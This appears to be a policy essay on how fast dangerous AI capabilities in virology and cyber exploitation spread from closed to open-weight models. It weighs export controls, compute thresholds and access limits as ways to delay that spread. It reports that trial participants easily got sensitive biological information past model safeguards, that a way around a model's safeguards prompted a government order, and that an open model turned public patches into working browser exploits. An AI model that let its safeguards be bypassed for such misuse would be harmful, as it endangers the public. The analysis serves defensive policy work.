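The second row is the most relevant because beginners make a lot of mistakes in the laboratory. By late 2025, every frontier model that AISI tested could beat the experts on this task. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions, and the best models scored almost 90% higher. Other language models marked the answers, and AISI is still working on how to check their marking.

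The non-profit SecureBio has a similar test, the Virology Capabilities Test, with 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts on questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In April 2026 SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test.

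### Open models caught up on written questions

OpenAI studied the second date in August 2025, while deciding whether to publish the weights of its gpt-oss model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave the model extra training to estimate the most a skilled, well-funded attacker could get out of it.

On OpenAI's biology tests, the model scored one point better than o3 on one test and worse on the others. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model from May 2025. The public had been able to use o3 since April, so the lag by SecureBio's tests was less than four months. The model still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

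OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that doing so might add slightly to what open models could do in biology. OpenAI was judging its own product, but its study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same extra training, so those models could probably do more than the comparison suggests.

The reasoning is more worrying if every developer uses it. Each new open model may be only slightly better than the last, so each release looks harmless by this standard, even though the total change over several years could be large.

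By 2026 the lag on the virology test had almost disappeared. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52%, the same as GPT-5.5, and both came out in April 2026. Human experts averaged 21.1%. On a related test about human pathogens, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 60.7%, compared with 64.7% for GPT-5.5.

These scores come from different testers, who may have set up the test differently. The virology test may also be close to its ceiling, since Kimi K2.6 and its successor, Kimi K3, both scored 50.5%. If so, a lag of zero is weak evidence about which model would be more useful in a laboratory.

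A private copy also matters because closed models refuse more often. SecureBio put dangerous questions to 52 models in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. The most cautious refused almost all of the questions, and no open-weight model refused nearly as many.

### What 153 novices achieved

The best evidence on the third date comes from a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in summer 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

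The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They got safety training but no teacher and no instructions for the tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
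| Grew cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. But so few people finished all three tasks that the first ratio is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. If they had doubled the odds of success, a trial this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

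Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks, which also included measuring liquids accurately and measuring genetic material. They estimated that people with models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold effect, but it does not rule out a twofold one. People with models also got further before they gave up or ran out of time, reaching each of the 22 recorded steps except one more often than the other group.

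Trials of computer-based tasks found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave written questions to 10 people without a scientific background and programming tasks to 47 people with one. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so closed models may not have been much of an obstacle in 2025.

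However, the blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that the novices' accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, so even with a model they got most answers wrong. The models often did better on their own than when novices used them.

AISI also found that non-experts who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for a virology experiment (interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI says its internal studies show that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks too, but it gives no success rates, so the results are hard to compare with Active Site's trial. AISI found that people who used the model more were more likely to succeed, while Hong and colleagues found no such link for growing cells.

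### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

If a model fails to help because the user lacks practical skill, better models may make little difference. But the 2025 result is already out of date if the obstacle is wrong advice from the model.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tried to separate the two in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They reviewed the chat records and laboratory notebooks of the 77 people with models, focusing on the DNA task. Before any practical work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered wrong materials along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones.

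| Stage of the DNA task | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Started in the group with models | 77 |
| Ordered any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Finished the task | 12 |

Of the 60 people, 29 made the right choices, and 12 of those 29 (41%) finished. If better advice had led all 60 to make the right choices and 41% had still finished, about 25 would have succeeded. If the advice had stayed the same but everyone's practical skill had been perfect, 29 would have succeeded. By this rough calculation, bad advice and lack of practical skill were obstacles of similar size.

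The figure of 25 is probably too high, because people who made the right choices in 2025 may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and give better answers to badly written questions. Repeating the trial with these models would probably show a larger effect.

Newer models still have trouble with some laboratory decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave models the records of 20 real research projects up to the point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the marking criteria. The models often had the necessary knowledge but did not use it until they got a one-sentence hint, and a novice would not know which hint to give.

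In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people who did not yet know the trial's results: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Their median forecast was that 27% of the group with models would finish the three core tasks, about five times the true figure. The virologists were furthest off, at 40%.

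After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that a repeat of the study would have a success rate of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If they are right, then in 2030, six years after models first beat experts at written troubleshooting, only about one novice in nine would finish the tasks in eight weeks. But the low success rate had just surprised them, and they may have overcorrected. They also made the new forecasts before anyone had shown how much of the failure was due to bad advice.

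### Why the lag could be many years

The argument for a long lag starts with tacit knowledge, skill that is hard to write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. People usually learn it by watching someone and then practising. In Active Site's trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that seeing the work done helped more than reading about it.

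Individual skills are also only part of a weapons programme. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that people overestimate the importance of written knowledge and underestimate how hard it is to make each stage of development work with the next and to build an organisation that lasts. Active Site's trial left out most of these difficulties. Participants got their laboratory and materials for free, did each task separately and did not have to hide their work from the police.

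The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money in the early 1990s, but its repeated attempts at biological attacks killed nobody, as far as anyone knows. Al-Qaeda recruited a trained microbiologist before 2001 but never produced a working biological weapon. If these groups failed with experts on their staff, expert advice from a chatbot may not be enough either. But these are only two cases, and both groups made mistakes that good advice might have prevented.

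The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of the argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades, because people and organisations change slowly even when the methods improve quickly. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it.

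Likewise, a group developing weapons would still have to reorganise its work around a new model. A criminal group may find that harder than a company would, because it cannot advertise for staff, ask suppliers for help or test its product openly. It also takes days or weeks to find out that an experiment has failed. As with self-driving cars, cheaper computation would not remove these obstacles.

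Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that most defences against misuse should lie outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can still catch the fraud. In biology, sellers of materials or laboratory services could similarly catch misuse that the model cannot detect.

### Why a few users could be enough

The first reply is that much of the tacit knowledge may not be very hard to acquire. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with a supervisor or weeks without one, that carrying out a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They think the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills. Active Site's results fit the lower end of these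 estimates, since more than half of the novices without models learned to grow cells within eight weeks. But only 9 of the 153 participants finished all three core tasks, so people who learn individual skills fairly quickly may still fail to complete a project.

Models can also teach some knowledge that used to be tacit. They can now comment on a photograph of a failed experiment, though 40% of the participants given models in Active Site's trial never uploaded an image. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, thinks models can replace some knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models can already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon. They base this on examples of what models can explain, which are much weaker evidence of what users can do than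 a laboratory trial.

A second reply is that people can pay others to do the practical work. NTI (2026), a non-profit working on nuclear and biological threats, reports that more and more companies sell biological design services online. Laboratories are also becoming more automated. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a system in Shanghai that turns a request in ordinary language into an experiment and runs it on laboratory machines. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its chemicals and fix broken equipment, but the person making the request needed less skill.

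Companies that do laboratory work for customers may shorten the lag, but they can check who their customers are and refuse orders, as the provider of a closed model can. A criminal with a private copy of a model would still need such a company or a private laboratory.

The strongest reply is that average adoption is the wrong measure for a weapon. Roughly speaking:

expected number of successes = number of people who try × each person's chance of success

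To use made-up numbers, ten trained people who each have a 2% chance of success are as dangerous as a thousand novices who each have a 0.02% chance. A biological attack needs only one group that learns faster than the rest, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that most organisations will take decades to make good use of AI. In 2001 someone killed five people in the United States by posting a biological agent in letters, and the FBI concluded that a single government scientist was responsible.

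That case also shows why trials with novices may miss part of the danger. The scientist whom the FBI blamed had years of experience and a laboratory. A model might help someone like that more than it would help a beginner, because an expert can recognise bad advice and ask better questions. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and thought its tendency to stick to general ideas would probably limit its help to novices, but that it might still help experienced people plan. Active Site's trial tested only novices, and METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run.

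The reply refutes the claim that slow average adoption makes us safe, but not the argument from failed programmes. Aum Shinrikyo was the kind of determined, well-funded group that the reply describes, and it failed. The remaining disagreement is about why such groups fail. If they mostly lack good advice, open models may already have lowered the barrier. If they mostly fail at organisation and practical work, the lag could be many years even though the models are free.

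Forecasters seem to think that laboratory skill is only part of the problem. Parry and colleagues asked them how likely a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, was to kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%. It only about doubled, to 0.7%, when they assumed that a new trial would find novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory with models as without them.

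If models start to make a large difference in the laboratory, the public may not find out for months. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. METR proposes a new trial every six months, with quicker written tests in between. It acknowledges that this would work only for releases a company can reverse or tighten after a trial finds a problem, which rules out open-weight models.

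## Controlling the spread and using the time before it

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so anyone who wants to control a dangerous capability has to act before then, and falling costs make this harder. The United States faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when it tried to keep powerful computers away from foreign weapons programmes while ordinary computers got faster every year.

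### A limit that rose a thousandfold

US companies needed a licence to export a computer to certain countries if its speed exceeded a set number of MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the US Congress's auditors, this unit measures a machine's raw speed, not how fast it runs any particular program. From January 1996 the rules divided countries into four tiers. They required no licence for exports to Western Europe and Japan, and essentially prohibited exports to countries such as Iran. The table shows the limits for the tier that included China, Russia and India.

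| Announced | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The 1999 and February 2000 limits come from Johnson's Senate testimony in *Export Controls* (2000). The three later limits come from GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). GAO calculated that the limit rose almost a thousandfold in the eight years from 1993, which means it doubled about every ten months.

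Ordinary computers repeatedly exceeded the export limit. Apple could not freely export even the slowest version of its 1999 desktop, the Power Mac G4, until the government raised the limit in January 2000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS by 2004. Many of them would have needed a licence under the 1996 rules, even for a civilian buyer.

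The 1996 limits relied on a Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, who concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control and that those of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. Such machines were small, easy to upgrade and sold in large numbers through resellers. About two years after a model went on sale, its first owners would start to replace it, and the manufacturer would lose track of the old machines.

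Export control therefore works only on computers more powerful than those sold on the mass market. The controlled machines must also have dangerous uses that cheaper ones can't serve, and the US limit gradually stopped meeting this condition. By 2002, computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the US Defense Department's own military computing needs. Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the limit on the market and on what it thought it could control, rather than on military uses.

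Buyers could also link many small computers into a cluster. When the limit was 28,000 MTOPS, people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed no licence. But government laboratories told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, so the limit still caused some inconvenience.

The evidence for the principle is weaker than its popularity suggests. GAO found that the Stanford study had no empirical analysis to support its claim that the computers were uncontrollable. In December 2001 officials justified the highest limit by naming ten companies that would soon sell machines that fast, but GAO found that only one was doing so by May 2002. The officials had relied on manufacturers, who wanted to export more.

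In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a measure that counts only high-precision arithmetic and gives extra weight to special scientific processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security took Chinese clusters of ordinary computers into account when it set the new limit in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The government stopped trying to control such clusters and concentrated on expensive, custom-built machines.

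### Why a limit on training computation decays

Some AI rules also use a computing threshold. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Crossing such a threshold usually triggers duties like testing and reporting rather than a ban.

The lag formula shows how long a fixed threshold can cover a particular capability. Let C0 be the number of operations needed to train a model with that capability at first, L the threshold and a the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Then:

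years until the capability slips under the threshold = ln(C0/L) / ln(a)

The threshold is measured in operations, not dollars, so hardware prices do not enter the calculation. Suppose that training a model with a given capability at first takes ten times as much computation as the threshold.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Time until the capability slips under | Operations needed after three years, as a share of the threshold |
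|---|---|---|
| 2.8× | 2.2 years | 46% |
| 10× | 1 year | 1% |
| 20× | 9 months | 0.1% |

To keep covering the same capability, regulators would have to lower the threshold every year, whereas US officials kept raising the limit on computers. If the computation needed for that capability fell tenfold each year, after three years the threshold would have to cover training runs a thousand times smaller. If hardware also delivered 49% more computation per dollar each year, a run that once cost $100 million would cost about $30,000, and regulators who began by monitoring a few large companies would have to monitor anyone able to spend that much.

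A count of training operations also does not capture some cheap ways of getting a capability, such as distilling a stronger model or letting a small model reason for longer each time it runs.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to know who is building the strongest models has a frontier target. It can look for the largest training runs and raise its threshold as those runs grow. Preventing misuse is a fixed-capability target, which corresponds to the fixed capability level used to measure lags.

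Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept falling. Inspectors would begin with large enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a big enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

### What each tool can delay

Companies and governments used several kinds of control in 2026, and each delays something different.

| Tool | What it can delay | What it cannot stop |
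|---|---|---|
| Limited release | Public use of one company's model | Another developer releasing an equivalent |
| Secret weights | Private copies of that model | An equivalent open-weight model |
| Chip export controls | Large training runs by foreign developers | Small runs, smuggling and better algorithms |
| Measures against distillation | Cheap imitation of a closed model | Independent progress |
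| Orders to withdraw a model | Use of a provider-controlled service | Use of private copies |

Limited release can be temporary or lasting. Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 to selected partners for two weeks and then published the weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Registration works until someone steals or leaks the weights, or until someone else publishes an equally capable open-weight model, which even perfect security would not prevent.

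Chip controls make it harder for rivals to train their own models. The think tank FDD (2025) argued that they delay China's work on frontier AI and give the United States time to spread its own systems. With training costs falling 15-fold a year, halving a follower's computing budget would set it back by about three months, and a tenfold cut would set it back by about ten. The delay could be longer, because followers also need chips for the experiments that make training more efficient.

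Toner considers chip controls useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. Just Security says export controls may provide more time, but questions whether they can still determine which country leads in AI, partly because so many developers around the world now build on open-weight models.

To hinder distillation, a provider can ban accounts that collect outputs in bulk and hide the reasoning that its model writes before answering. Neither measure fully prevents it, since about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and a follower could collect that many through many accounts. Distillation might make followers three times as efficient, though that figure is little better than a guess. If it does, blocking it entirely would add about five months to their lag at the 15-fold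 rate. That would double a five-month lag, so these measures could matter as much as a deep cut in chip supplies.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In a more abrupt move on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, which the company had released to the public three days earlier, and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

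The letter did not say exactly what the danger was. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the technique had found only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do such work just as well. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders could not easily assess the government's case because the government had not published it.

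The government relaxed the controls at the end of June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

The order took effect within hours because the models ran on Anthropic's servers. A similar order could not have withdrawn GLM-5.3 after Z.ai published its weights in August. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

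The government also became involved in deciding who could use new models. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). In July, CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations got access to the latest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approved companies' releases.

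By mid-October the administration still had not published its framework for testing and releasing models. Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that people outside the government did not know which models the framework covered.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner calls the time between a frontier model and its widely available equivalents an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner offers the idea in reply to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed stopping the spread of dangerous models by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models. Toner is open to all three measures as ways to delay the spread, but thinks trying to prevent it indefinitely would fail and would require intrusive surveillance.

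*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. This can include better use of AI by defenders, but also training hospital staff or planning how to restore electricity after an attack.

A buffer gets longer if developers delay the date when a capability becomes widely available, or if researchers recognise earlier that it is coming. Earlier recognition needs no restrictions on anyone. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, and most defenders could not use those weeks to prepare.

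Buffers have turned out shorter than Toner suggested. In 2025 she wrote that a capability that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip within only a couple of years. Epoch AI later estimated 6 to 12 months. For hacking, AISI measured 4 to 7 months before equivalent open-weight models came out, though those models need much more than one gaming chip.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, or that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much more dangerous. The strategy also assumes that the threat comes from people misusing AI. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because society has no experience with that problem.

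### Ten thousand flaws to fix

Project Glasswing was the most ambitious attempt in 2026 to use the time before a dangerous capability spreads. In April, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview so that they could look for flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. OpenAI ran a comparable programme called Daybreak.

The Glasswing defenders had found over 10,000 flaws by the end of August, but that number is a poor measure of how much safer anyone became. After a flaw is found, somebody must confirm it, write a fix, test the fix and send it to users, who must then install it. Fixing 10,000 flaws in the 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the end of August would have meant finishing about 70 a day.

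Fixes can help attackers too. In open-source software, developers often publish a fix before most users receive it, and the change reveals where the flaw was during this delay, called the patch gap. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, April 2026) predicted that attackers would increasingly exploit flaws that were known but not yet fixed on users' machines.

Epoch AI tested this danger in autumn 2026. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that GLM-5.3 used published fixes to build working attacks on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks could have stolen files from someone who just visited a malicious web page. Each cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours to build, with the fastest taking 12.

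The $1,000 is a small part of what Ament and colleagues spent on Firefox. The total was over $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. An attacker starting from nothing might have to spend much more than $1,000 on the first attack. The six successes are not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions exploited the same flaw, which nobody had made public. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

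Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, even though the researchers spent about $100,000 on them too. The researchers thought a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Neither the companies that ran GLM-5.3 for the experiment nor the model's own safeguards blocked it.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Suppose developers publish fixes at random times during the week and each one reaches users in the next update. An attacker who needs two days would be ready before the update for about 70% of the fixes, and one who needs 12 hours for about 93%. Some fixes wait longer than one update, so the exposure may be worse. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, which is a small burden compared with restricting a model. Secrecy offers less protection if attackers can recover the changes from the finished program, as Anthropic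 showed Mythos could do with Windows.

Releasing many fixes at once can therefore create new risks for anyone who updates slowly. Glasswing was still clearly valuable, because attackers can exploit any unfixed flaw they find independently. But an early-access programme that pays only for finding flaws leaves the slowest part of the work to others.

### Who benefits from the delay?

Supporters of control can point to the head start that Glasswing gave defenders. A few months can be valuable even if nobody can stop the spread.

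The history of computer controls also gives them some support. According to GAO, when the government raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, foreign weapons programmes could buy machines they had found difficult to build themselves. The old limit therefore still had some value, even though clusters existed.

Opponents object that control gives a few organisations power over everyone else. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, and the government later took part in such choices. Foreign hospitals, small security companies and volunteers who maintain important software may be left out. The June order cut off defenders along with everyone else, and Anthropic pointed out that defenders use the same abilities every day to keep systems safe.

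Strict control also takes a lot of effort. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* gives the example of nuclear weapons, whose control has required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were at least partly enforceable because a weapon needs enriched uranium. A columnist in Lawfare calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to do more to protect their own systems.

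Most of the case for control concerns the next few months, and most of the case against it concerns the long run, so the two conflict less than they seem to. A short delay is easier to justify if many defenders get access during it and the rules are public. Concentration of power is a much stronger objection to an unpublished framework with no end date than to a two-week pause before a release.

The objection that restricting access hurts defenders is harder to dismiss. If only 50 organisations can use a model, they will find flaws in software that thousands of other people must repair without it. Wider access would speed up the repairs but make leaks and misuse more likely. The right number of users depends on how well the provider can monitor them, and Anthropic itself suspects that someone will eventually get around any provider's safeguards.

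### Where a few months are enough

Extra months help most with widely used software that updates itself, because a finished fix can reach millions of computers at almost no cost. Extra months help much less with industrial equipment or hospital systems that owners seldom update. If an operator installs fixes once a year, a four-month delay may end before the next update. Such operators would have to use the time to change how they work, which is why Toner suggests a large programme to train and support the companies that run critical infrastructure.

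Sexualised images of real people have no equivalent of a software fix. A photograph that is already public cannot be protected from this misuse, and nobody can withdraw the image generators people already have. Delaying a better generator postpones some harm, but most of the available protection depends on what websites allow and how quickly they remove abusive images.

Biological threats are worse, because they could do much more harm and preparing for them is slow. Toner suggests vaccines against whole families of viruses, stocks of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Governments could buy equipment fairly quickly, but a broad vaccine may take many years to develop, and the doses must then be manufactured and delivered. An extra four months before an open-weight release would make little difference to that work.

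Much of the buffer for biological advice has gone. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens, and open-weight models have since caught up with closed ones on written virology questions. The practical obstacles in the previous section may leave more time, but nobody knows how much. Checks on DNA orders and laboratory services are the nearest equivalent to controlling uranium, because an attacker with a private copy of the best model may still need those suppliers. These checks don't depend on keeping any model secret, so governments can strengthen them now.
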